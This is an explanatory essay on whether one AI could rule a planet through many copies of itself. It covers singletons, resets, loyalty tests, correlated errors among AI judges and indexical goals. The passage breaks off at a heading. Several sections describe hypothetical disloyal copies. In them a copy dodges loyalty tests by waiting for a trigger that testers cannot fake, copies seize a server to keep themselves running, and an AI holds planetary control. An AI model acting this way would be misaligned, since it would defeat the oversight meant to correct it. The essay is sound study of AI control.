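# Could one AI govern a planet through many copies of itself?

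## What it means for one AI to govern through copies

Government by copies is a hypothetical arrangement in which one artificial intelligence governs a planet by running many instances of itself in different places. Whoever holds the file that defines an AI system can run it on many machines at once. A human government has to recruit officials who have their own interests and loyalties, but an AI with enough computers could put itself into every ministry, port and power station. It is much less clear whether the copies would still be one AI in any sense that matters for government, or whether they would stop following a common direction once they had separate jobs and separate information.

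No such system exists, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from theoretical arguments, computer networks that have to keep many machines in agreement, states, firms, living bodies, experiments on language models (the AI systems behind today's chatbots), and the groups of AI agents that companies already run.

### What copies share and what they do not

Training sets a language model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Copying the model means copying those numbers. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model, with its own inputs and memory.

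Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for Claude users, explains where a model's information is stored. The weights hold what the model learned in training. The context holds the text and data that one particular copy has received so far. The rest is in notes that one instance saves and a later instance reads. For example, if a user states a preference on Tuesday, a new instance on Thursday finds a note of it at the start of its context and acts on it.

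Of these, only the weights come with every copy. Each copy has its own context, which is limited in size. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, compares the context to working memory and puts the limit at up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model, with accuracy and recall getting worse as the text grows. When a conversation nears the limit, the software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, which may omit some details. The notes are ordinary files outside the model, and with Anthropic's memory tool, whoever runs the application controls where and how to store them. A centre could give its copies a common memory by pointing them all at the same files, but it would have to arrange this separately.

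Training one copy further on new material also affects only that copy, because the other copies' weights stay the same. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes between models that descend from the same original training run and models that have exactly the same weights. A copy that is trained further still shares its original training run with the others, but its weights no longer match theirs.

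*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, points out that "copying an AI" can mean different things. One can copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or both of these with the whole conversation so far. Copying everything produces two processes that have the same information until one receives input the other doesn't.

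Suppose an operator starts two copies on a Monday with identical weights and identical instructions to keep the region supplied with food and report to the centre every evening. One copy goes to a seaport, the other to an inland province in a drought. The port copy handles shipping schedules and customs disputes, twice catches the harbour office giving false figures, and writes itself a note to check that office's numbers. The inland copy reads well levels and petitions from farmers. By Thursday each has filled its context and is working from a summary of its own week so far. On Sunday the centre orders both to move a third of the inland grain reserve to the coast. The order looks routine to the port copy, but the inland copy has good grounds to object, based on evidence that its short evening reports left out.

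The two copies still have identical weights, and neither has malfunctioned. They differ only in their context and notes. The operator wanted this difference, since a copy that absorbed nothing local would be useless for local government. If the operator now trains each copy on the records of its week, their weights will differ too, and wiping the notes will no longer make the copies alike.

Copies of one AI can diverge even when they receive identical inputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then normally draws one from that distribution, as the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*. Two copies with the same context can therefore write different first sentences, and each copy's sentence then becomes part of the context for what it writes next.

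Philosophers disagree about which of these things is "the AI". Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates: the model as an abstract function, the hardware that runs it, or the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate because one processor can serve many conversations at once, and one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On that view, a planetary government by copies would consist of many related AIs rather than one.

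For the question of control, I think it would be a mistake to wait for that dispute to end.

 

Arbel and colleagues define an agent by its behaviour. They treat any entity, or collection of entities, as one agent if it acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of goals, whatever it is made of. Their running example is an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection. Whether these count as one agent or eighteen depends on whether they work together toward the same goals, which can't be determined from their shared weights alone.

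### The singleton

The standard term for a world under one decision-maker is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

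A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler, such as a world in which all advanced cultures have converged on the same basic values, or one in which a single moral code has spread everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it. All of these can solve global coordination problems, for example by stopping an arms race that no single state can safely leave.

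The definition of a singleton describes an outcome and leaves open how anyone would reach it. It includes the power to prevent internal threats, so an AI that ran every ministry on Earth, but whose copies could secede and stay independent, would not be a singleton. The definition does allow disagreement. Bostrom says a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The inland copy in the grain example may think the order foolish and say so. The system needs only subordination, meaning that the copy follows the centre's decision even when its own judgement or interest favours a different one.

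Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open. He based this mainly on a historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and on technologies such as surveillance that might make central control easier. He noted that cryptography could make it harder. The trend is in human organisation, so none of this bears directly on whether an AI's copies would obey it.

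### Three ways to arrange the copies

In a system of central command, one part of the AI makes the decisions and the other copies carry them out. The centre might be a single copy with special authority or a group of copies that decides jointly. The system works only if orders and reports get through and the copies accept the orders.

In another design, no copy commands the others. Each pursues the same goal and works out locally what that goal requires. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the coordination problems that mixed purposes cause in human groups. The argument is sound for copies that share a goal, but it assumes that they do. Even then, the copies would need a way to decide, for example, whether the port copy or the inland copy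 should get the grain.

A hierarchy with regional centres lies between these. The top level sets general policy, regional copies make most decisions, and local copies answer to their region. Arbel and colleagues propose something similar on a smaller scale, for human-owned companies run by AIs. A managing AI holds a digital certificate that authorises the company's acts, and it can grant narrow permissions to subordinate AIs. A planetary version would strain communications less than central command does. But it would give regional copies wide powers and many subordinates, so a disloyal regional copy could lead its whole region to defect.

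### Four conditions

For one AI to govern a planet through copies, four things have to be true at once.

Condition 1: Enough copies can run to do the work of government.

Condition 2: The copies can communicate, and can agree on what the system has decided.

Condition 3: The copies keep the same goal over time.

Condition 4: The centre can detect copies that no longer follow it, and can replace them.

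The first condition concerns hardware. AI Impacts notes that software can quickly make accurate copies of itself until they fill the available machines, so machines and power limit the number of copies, whereas a human state would run short of trained people. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because honest and willing copies can still act on different versions of the latest order.

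The third condition is that the copies share a goal, which they can do while holding different beliefs. The two copies in the example disagree about the grain reserve, but both may still want the region fed. Yet identical weights do not guarantee a common interest. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that five models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of answers before receiving further training on the point. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software copies of human brains, which would diverge after copying, and argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

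Condition 4 has two parts, detection and replacement, and detection looks harder. Arbel and colleagues observe that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. A centre that watched only behaviour might have flagged the inland copy for objecting and approved a port copy that was quietly pursuing a different goal. Replacement is simpler in principle. The centre resets the copy, which means stopping it and starting a new one from a saved and tested state.

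How much each condition matters depends on the design. Central command depends heavily on communication. A clan without a commander depends almost entirely on the goal staying the same, and because it has no centre to detect deviant copies, the copies would have to police one another. In a hierarchy, somebody must also check the regional centres. The third and fourth conditions can partly substitute for each other, since a system that catches deviant copies quickly can tolerate more of them.

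### Divergence and shared failure

Government by copies can go wrong in two ways. In divergence, some copies start to act against the centre while the rest stay the same. The cause might be drift in a copy's behaviour, bad local information, an attacker's instructions or extra training that went wrong. In shared failure, all the copies fail together because they come from the same model and so have the same fault.

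When a copy seems to have diverged, the centre can usually check it against a reference copy, put a decision to a vote among several copies, or reset the suspect copy to a saved state. These remedies work only if most copies and the saved state are sound. If the fault is in the weights they all share, the suspect copy matches the reference, the majority votes for the error, and the reset restores the fault.

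Suppose three copies decide by majority vote, and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two copies are wrong together in about 0.03% of decisions, so voting cuts the error rate more than thirtyfold. If the errors all come from the shared weights and occur on the same decisions, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single copy, and adding more copies doesn't help. Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because some of their errors come from context and some from the model.

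The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes this failure worse. The LessWrong post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that AIs with nearly the same weights would probably cooperate very easily. Easy cooperation serves a bad goal as well as a good one, so if the whole population has a bad goal, perfect subordination would only carry it out more efficiently. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* adds that hidden disloyalty, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, is more correlated across models with a common training history. Replacing a suspect copy with a closely related model may therefore achieve little.

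In practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart. A fault in the weights may appear only in certain situations, such as when a copy runs short of supplies and loses contact with the centre. The first copy to meet that situation will look like the only faulty one. One test is to give a fresh copy the same context and see whether it does the same thing. If it does so repeatedly, there is reason to suspect every other copy, including those that have behaved perfectly.

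Using different, separately trained models helps prevent one flaw from affecting all of them. But it gives up some of the sameness that made copies attractive as officials, and it makes divergence more likely. Bostrom saw the same tension in singletons generally. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and healthier societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it lacks these checks. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies and regional diversity within itself to reduce the danger.

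## The argument that copies can be kept to one purpose, and the objections

Copies that work in different places take in different information, and their goals may shift as a result. Shulman's 2010 paper describes a simple remedy, which is to delete every copy before it has had time to change much. The paper concerns software copies of human brains, or emulations, which nobody can build yet. But most of the argument applies to any mind that can be saved as a file and restarted, including a language model.

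### Test, copy, delete, replace

Shulman begins with ordinary work, which people do much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start a new copy from that state for each short task. The employer would delete each copy when it finished its task. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. If a job required learning first, the employer could let one copy learn, save its new state, and start the short-lived copies from there.

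He then uses the same procedure to secure loyalty.

Step 1: Save a mind in one particular state, with whatever motives and loyalties it has at that moment.

Step 2: Start copies of that state and test them exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.

Step 3: If the state passes, start as many working copies from it as there are jobs.

Step 4: Delete each working copy after a short period, before its values can move far, and start another from the same state.

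A ministry cannot test human officials this way, because a candidate will remember a staged bribe. Testers who hold a saved mind can stage the bribe a thousand times with small changes, starting from the saved state each time so that the mind has no memory of earlier trials. What they learn about the saved state applies to every working copy at the moment it starts.

It holds less well the longer the copy works, and Shulman gives no figure for how long is too long. But a copy with a short life spends more of it preparing to work. Suppose the inland copy from the grain example needs an hour to read the files on wells, stores and petitions. Reading takes up a tenth of its time if the centre deletes it after ten hours, and half if the centre deletes it after two. The centre could save a new state after the reading, as Shulman suggests for longer jobs, but that state would differ slightly from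 the one the testers examined, so they ought to test it again.

Human emulations would also have to accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that accept it for the sake of shared aims a superorganism. He thinks some people would be willing. On some views of personal identity, being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who saw deletion as death might still accept it, as a soldier does, if other copies would carry on the work. Whoever chose which people to emulate could look for such attitudes and then strengthen them through experiments on copies.

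### Why competition might favour superorganisms

Shulman argues that the market would bring this about without anyone planning it. Owners of emulations would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its hardware cost, so wages would fall until they only just covered the hardware. At that point, a slightly more productive lineage could outbid the others for hardware.

Emulations that accept deletion would have a substantial advantage. Their owners can always use them at their best. They can also test teaching methods or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. A lineage with shared aims can limit how freely it copies itself, which keeps the price of an improvement high without patent law. Emulations that insist on staying alive would no longer be able to afford the hardware.

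A government could forbid all this within its borders, but Shulman takes seriously the estimate that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. At that rate, a country that allowed superorganisms would soon overtake one that did not. He also gives an example from war, in which either of two powers can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the loss like its everyday deletions and replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware.

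Only a world government that could control the competition, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, would stop this process, and superorganisms would make one easier to set up. Shulman imagines one trusted mind state copied billions of times to staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. There might be one such official for every other resident, and fresh copies would replace the old ones after a short time on duty. Shulman says the same force could prevent the building of weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

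He also describes an arrangement for two states that distrust each other, one run by copies of one person and the other by copies of another. To monitor a treaty, they send joint teams with members from both lineages, running inside a program whose code anyone can read. Each member can raise the alarm independently. Messages out of the team are short and public, so that nobody can hide secret messages in them, and the team regularly returns to its saved state, so that members cannot carry home what they learned about the other side's defences. While the police force depends on its members being the same, the treaty team needs them to be different so that each can catch the other's lineage cheating.

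### The objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011). He rejects the general claim that, because coordination helps and values are easy to share, evolution leads to ever larger units with shared values. He grants a small part of the narrower claim that emulations make sharing values especially easy.

His most basic objection is that the argument, as he reads it, treats a mind's values as a small file that one could install unchanged in every part of a large system. He doubts that large minds are built like that. If a mind's values are bound up with the habits and skills it uses in its work, then learning a new job carries some risk of changing what it wants. Parts of a system that adapt to different places would then grow apart in values as well as in skill, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of resources. Today's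 language models give this worry some support, since training adjusts a single set of weights and produces no separate file of goals.

Deletion prevents that kind of divergence, but it also destroys whatever the copy had learned. Hanson expects a system of short-lived copies of one central mind to innovate much less. The centre might try to gather the lessons before it deletes any copies, but he sees no easy way to merge minds adapted to different tasks into one that keeps all their adaptations. If the port copy has learned which harbour clerks to distrust and the inland copy has learned which wells fail first, a single mind chosen because it does both jobs tolerably could well be worse at each than the copy that specialised in it.

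He also points out that an animal's brain pursues more unified aims than its family or species does, and that a team or firm pursues more unified aims than a nation. He takes this as evidence that sharing values gets harder as groups get larger. If emulations made it easier, he would expect groups with common values to be somewhat larger than they are now, but still far smaller than a whole civilisation. But no family, firm or nation has ever been able to restore its members from a saved state, so the pattern may simply reflect the lack of that tool. Much then depends on whether an organisation can restore its members this way without losing the adaptation he wants to keep.

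Even perfect agreement on values, he notes, is compatible with quite poor coordination, as in the dispute over the grain reserve.

Hanson proposes property rights, contracts and trade instead. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He compares this with farmers, who have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and he thinks applying the same rules among copies of one person would add little burden. Devotion to a superorganism would have greater drawbacks. Evolution and culture have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time, so he suspects that making them more loyal would damage something else, such as mental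 agility.

This works better as an account of the economy than of government, because somebody has to enforce the contracts. If the enforcers are also copies working for pay, the centre needs another reason to expect they won't seize what they guard. Shulman wanted his uniform police to provide that reason.

In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes that employers would probably train one worker intensively for a range of tasks and then copy that worker many times. He thinks such copies would agree on values more easily and could coordinate a bit better, but he sees no particular reason to expect this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

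Most of these objections concern lost efficiency, which decides the outcome when an AI has rivals. An AI that already governed the planet would have no rivals, so it could tolerate less capable officials. The doubt about whether values can be separated from the rest of the mind is different, because it would remain even if the AI had ample resources and no opposition.

### The fuller case, and what it assumes

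*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) develops the optimistic side much further. Shulman co-wrote it, so it should count as an extension of his argument, not as independent support. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that held to a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It does not claim that anyone is likely to do so.

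They assume that people can solve the alignment problem, that is, learn to build AI systems that pursue the goals their builders intend. They acknowledge that nobody has a solution and that humanity currently understands how to control advanced AI less well than how to control people, but they suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution. They also think that a lasting institution requires solving only an easy version of the problem, because the AI could be merely human-level, its values could be slightly off, and its builders could check it using very slow and wasteful methods.

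They also assume a dominant institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and have equipped to defend itself. These assumptions are linked, since slow and wasteful checking is practical only if the institution can stop everyone else from running faster, less careful systems. So the case does not cover an AI that is still competing for power, and the 2010 argument was based on competition.

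### Storage and resets

Keeping the goal itself intact is the easy part. If the centre stores the same data many times, the chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially with their number. Storing them in many places guards against earthquakes and fires. Calculations can be protected in a similar way if several machines carry out each step and pass the most common result to the next. The total work for a calculation of *w* steps grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the extra work per step. If a goal is too subtle to write down, Finnveden and colleagues would store a whole mind that understands it, which the institution could start up and question about unforeseen cases.

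None of this answers Hanson's doubt about values, as the authors acknowledge. Error correction ensures that a machine carries out its program faithfully, but a copy could read a year of petitions and come to see its task differently without any error in its calculations.

Supporters of the argument rely first on frequent resets to prevent that sort of change, for any task that doesn't need a long memory. They also have a partial answer to the objection about lost adaptation. For each skill a field requires, the institution would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that supplies the skill, test the result thoroughly and use it as a new starting point. This would produce a set of tested specialists that stay separate and so don't need to be merged.

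That should work for skills that many copies need and that change slowly, such as surveying or tax law. It works much less well for what the inland copy found out this week, which matters in one province and will soon be out of date. Written notes could carry such knowledge across a reset, but they would also carry the old copy's judgements. A copy that had grown resentful of the coast would leave slanted notes for its replacement to read.

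### Supervision by fresher copies

Some work can't be cut into short pieces. Finnveden and colleagues propose a hierarchy of supervision for such work, in which copies that have learned little check the ones that have learned a lot. A copy doing research might think about a problem for months, while copies that have spent far less time on it have to approve every new insight or design. The supervisors would not always know whether a decision was the best one, but they could block anything catastrophic.

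This is the most direct reply to the objection that value differences take a lot of work to find. Checking results for danger is easier for a supervisor than comparing two whole minds. The institution also keeps its experienced copies, so it loses less adaptation than it would by deleting them.

The difficulty is that the supervisor has to judge from a summary. The paper points out that unless a summary contains every crucial fact, it is usually easy to make a good decision sound terrible, so the less informed copy should need very strong grounds before it concludes that the other has gone wrong. But a supervisor who demands strong grounds will also let small changes through, one after another. A fresh supervisor who hasn't seen the wells or the petitions might mistake the inland copy's objection for disloyalty. Or it might routinely excuse such refusals, even from a copy that really has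 turned against the centre.

### One interpreter of the goal

Supervisors also need a standard to check the other copies against. Each supervisor could have its own full understanding of the institution's goal, or a central body could interpret the goal and leave the supervisors to check only that the other copies mean to do what that body wants. For a complicated goal, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer central interpretation, as far as the speed of communication allows.

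The argument for having every copy follow the centre's interpretation of the goal is practical. The centre can put a great deal of effort into getting one interpretation right, and a copy that doesn't know how the goal applies can ask. Supervisors can test separately whether a copy knows roughly what the centre would say and whether it is motivated to act on that. If every region kept its own version of the values, small differences between the versions might grow into conflicts.

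This measure does the most to answer Hanson's point about scale, because getting a planet of officials to share a whole outlook is far harder than getting them to share only a willingness to defer. It may also make some drift harmless, since a copy can change its opinions about grain or taxes and still follow the centre. It does not help if the willingness to defer itself drifts.

Central interpretation also creates a single point of failure, so the proposal includes several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before issuing any ruling. For a hard case, the institution would start its judges afresh from storage, so that they had learned only what the case required. It would describe the case differently to each judge, with the arguments in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. If the verdict depended on the order, that would be a sign that something other than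 the goal was determining it.

### Tests of loyalty

*AGI and Lock-in* follows the 2010 plan for testing but gives more attention to how a disloyal copy might cheat. Testers would simulate many more crises than routine days. They might make the institution's survival seem to depend on the copy, or let the copy notice a colleague behaving suspiciously and see whether it reported this. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the copy would know which details could give the test away and could remove them. The testers could also examine the copy's internal computations, and would have grounds for suspicion if it was trying to work out whether it was in a test.

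But testers can't fake every situation. A copy might behave well until it saw something easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Or it might wait until it had seen several years of detailed events, which would be impractical to simulate. The paper proposes supervising a copy whenever something like this turns up, or relying on reading its internals, but acknowledges significant uncertainty about how readable future systems will be.

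Tests can make a change in values easier to detect, but they don't address Hanson's suspicion that extreme loyalty makes a mind worse at other things. Contracts might also have brought most of the same benefits more efficiently, and none of these measures rules that out. An institution that already dominates the world can ignore both objections, because no more efficient rival can replace it. It would also need no human soldiers or officials, who might withdraw their support.

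### The authors' own doubt about learning

Finnveden and colleagues come close to agreeing with their critic on the central question. They observe that humans, the only general intelligence we know, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI is the same, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift its values. They also note that most goals refer to other concepts, so a goal may change when the meaning of those concepts changes. For example, an AI told to preserve democracy would have to decide who counts as a voter in a country where some citizens can copy themselves.

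They consider their arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders solid, and those about keeping AI systems motivated somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal drift it wanted to. The paper contains no experiments, but researchers have since measured drift in language models directly.

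As a last resort, the institution can stop learning. It could keep its copies away from arguments that had unsettled earlier ones, halt philosophy, or in the extreme halt technology and social change. The authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with stagnation. This means accepting all of the lost innovation that Hanson objects to. It would also burden the people the AI governed, since an institution avoiding certain ideas would have to stop others from inventing or spreading them.

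### Votes among judges who make the same mistakes

*AGI and Lock-in* also proposes majority votes among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. Finnveden and colleagues recommend this for effectively random drift and note that redundancy removes uncorrelated errors. In the earlier example of a vote among three copies, errors were either all independent or all shared, but a mixture is more realistic.

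If five judges each err in 1% of decisions, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err. There are ten ways to choose three judges out of five, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 1 in 100,000. The cases with four or five errors add almost nothing. But if a common cause, such as a false report they all read or a blind spot from their training, misleads all five once in 1,000 decisions, the error rate rises to about 1 in 990. A government that made a million decisions a day would then get about 1,010 of them wrong instead of 10. With a hundred judges, independent errors would almost never produce a wrong majority, but the common cause would still produce about 1,000 wrong decisions a day.

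*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that their shared circumstances make a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. So if shared influences make every judge less reliable but still right more often than wrong, a large enough vote will find the truth, although it will take more voters. Correlation makes large votes fail on questions where most copies lean toward the wrong answer.

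Such questions seem to be common for copies of one language model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model voted on every item once at a setting meant to suppress randomness and three times with some randomness. The correlation of errors between random runs of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three such runs was barely better than one run.

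They also derive the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many judges as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*), where *p* is the accuracy of one judge, *ρ* is the correlation of errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each judge is right 99% of the time, a correlation of 0.84 leaves an error of about 0.56%, so even infinitely many copies would not halve the error of a single copy. With a correlation of 0.58, roughly what Li and Hai found between openly available models from different families, the remaining error is about 0.11%, close to the one in 1,000 in the example. These figures are only illustrations, because correlations measured on benchmark questions may not hold for the rare errors of a very reliable judge.

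Those repeated runs all received the same text, however, and the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* was to give the judges different backgrounds. Some evidence on that comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, which used 21 combinations of model and instructions as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and a new set of instructions added little compared with a new family. A standard formula converts such figures into a number of independent votes: *n* judges with average correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The 21 judges were worth about 2.6. They still did better as a panel than any one of them alone. By the same formula, judges with a correlation of 0.53 can never be worth more than 1.9 independent votes, however many there are. (The correlations in this formula are between the errors themselves.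 Li and Hai estimate an underlying correlation on a different scale, so one cannot compare the two sets of numbers directly.)

A vote also fails when the copies misjudge a whole group of people in the same direction. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models the profiles of real American voters and had them predict each person's vote in three presidential elections. The models were right about roughly 85% of individuals, but for some groups the predicted vote share was off by 10 points or more. Asking the models several times and taking the majority answer did not reduce these group errors. An AI that polled its own copies to find out what a province wanted could get a clear and stable answer that was wrong.

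### Judges from different makers

Using models from different companies instead of copies helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence bears on another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72% accurate, no better than the best single model, while independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so an answer counted as wrong sometimes matched the view of a human minority.

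*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from how the paper measures error, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Both studies used models that have since been overtaken, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

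A centre could require unanimity before doing anything drastic. If each of five judges wrongly approves a bad proposal a quarter of the time, independent judges would all approve it about once in a thousand cases, while perfectly correlated judges would all approve it in a quarter of cases. Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

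*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having the judges talk the case over. Discussion might uncover a mistake that only some of them had made, or it might spread the mistake to the rest. Spiro cites earlier research on human crowds in which just seeing other people's predictions could reduce the variety of opinion and make the combined forecast worse.

Shared errors weaken supervision too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from the same company or with the same design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A fresh copy of an AI is about as similar a judge of an experienced copy as one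 could find, so it should be good at noticing what the experienced copy has picked up since its last reset but bad at noticing faults that both had from the start. For such faults, the mixed teams that Shulman designed for treaties between rivals look more promising than his uniform police, provided that the lineages differ more than today's models do.

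## Why identical copies may still want different things

Resets and fresh supervisors are meant to catch copies that have changed. But two unchanged copies can still come into conflict if their shared goal contains a word like "me", because the word refers to a different copy in each case.

Philosophers call words like "me" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who uses them. Arbel and colleagues apply the term to goals. An agent has an indexical, or self-referring, goal if it counts the goal as met only when the agent itself achieves it. A runner who wants to win a race does not get what she wants when her twin sister wins it. Similarly, "keep the power grid running" refers to the same grid in every copy of an AI, but "keep me running" refers to whichever copy holds the goal.

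Suppose a flood destroys the computers that run both copies and leaves one spare server with room for only one of them. Both copies score each possible outcome by the same goal and work for the one with the highest score. If the goal is to keep the grid running, and the port copy can keep power on in 90% of homes while the inland copy can manage 70%, both want the port copy to have the server, so the inland copy shuts itself down. If the goal is "keep me running", the port copy gives a score of 1 to getting the server and 0 to losing it, and the inland copy's scores are the reverse. They then want opposite things even though their code is identical. Better evening reports might have settled the grain dispute, but no report would settle this conflict.

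It is unclear whether training gives an AI goals that refer to itself. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI trained to be helpful may come to want to be the one that helps, and not just want the user to get help. When only one copy is working on a task, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so a developer could easily miss the difference. Meinke objects in a forum comment that the arguments for expecting self-referring goals could equally show that a model's early training on text favours goals about the outside world.

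### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Self-interested copies can often gain from cooperating. Suppose the port copy and the inland copy can take turns on the server. Each must decide, without hearing from the other, whether to share it or try to seize it. If both try to seize it, they disrupt each other's work and lose running time.

| | Inland copy shares | Inland copy seizes |
|---|---|---|
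| **Port copy shares** | Each runs for 2 days | Port 0 days, inland 3 days |
| **Port copy seizes** | Port 3 days, inland 0 days | Each runs for 1 day |

Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. They call sharing "cooperating" and seizing "defecting".

The causal argument for defecting starts from the fact that neither copy's choice affects the other's. If the inland copy shares, the port copy gets three days by seizing and two by sharing. If the inland copy seizes, the port copy gets one day by seizing and none by sharing. Seizing gains a day either way, so the port copy should seize. The inland copy reasons the same way, so each runs for one day when each could have run for two.

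In the evidential argument, a copy's own choice is evidence of what the other copy will choose. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students who are given the same sum and must reach the same answer. If the copies must choose alike, the only possible results are two days each or one day each, so each should share. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* notes that some decision theorists apply it to any sufficiently similar opponent, though Barasz and colleagues call it controversial to say that similar reasoning ability is enough.

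A causal reasoner can accept that the two choices will probably match and still deny that this is a reason to share. On this view, the port copy's sharing is evidence that the inland copy will share too, but does not cause it to. Evidential reasoners reply that pairs who think as they do end up with twice as many days. The causal reasoner can answer that this makes it better to have been built to cooperate, but that the designer decides how copies are built. If the designer makes every copy share with probability *x*, independently of the others, each copy runs for 1 + *x* days on average, so the designer should set *x* to 1. Causal reasoners can agree with that and still defect if the designer has left the choice to them.

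The evidential argument also weakens as the copies become less alike. If *q* is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is, then sharing gives 2*q* days on average and seizing gives *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Sharing is better only if *q* is above 3/4. For two fresh copies reading the same text, *q* might well be that high. After the port copy has spent a week on harbour fraud and the inland copy a week on dry wells, it might be lower, and neither copy has an easy way to estimate it.

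If only one copy can have the server, the copies could draw lots. Each flips a coin 20 times to make a random number, they exchange numbers, and the higher one wins, with about one chance in a million of a tie. But once they know the numbers, the copies are in different positions, so the loser's refusal to shut down would be little evidence of what the winner would do. The evidential argument therefore gives the copies a better reason to agree to the lottery than to honour its result.

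Researchers have had language models play games like this against themselves. These experiments can show what a model does, but not which argument is right.

### Programs that can read each other's code

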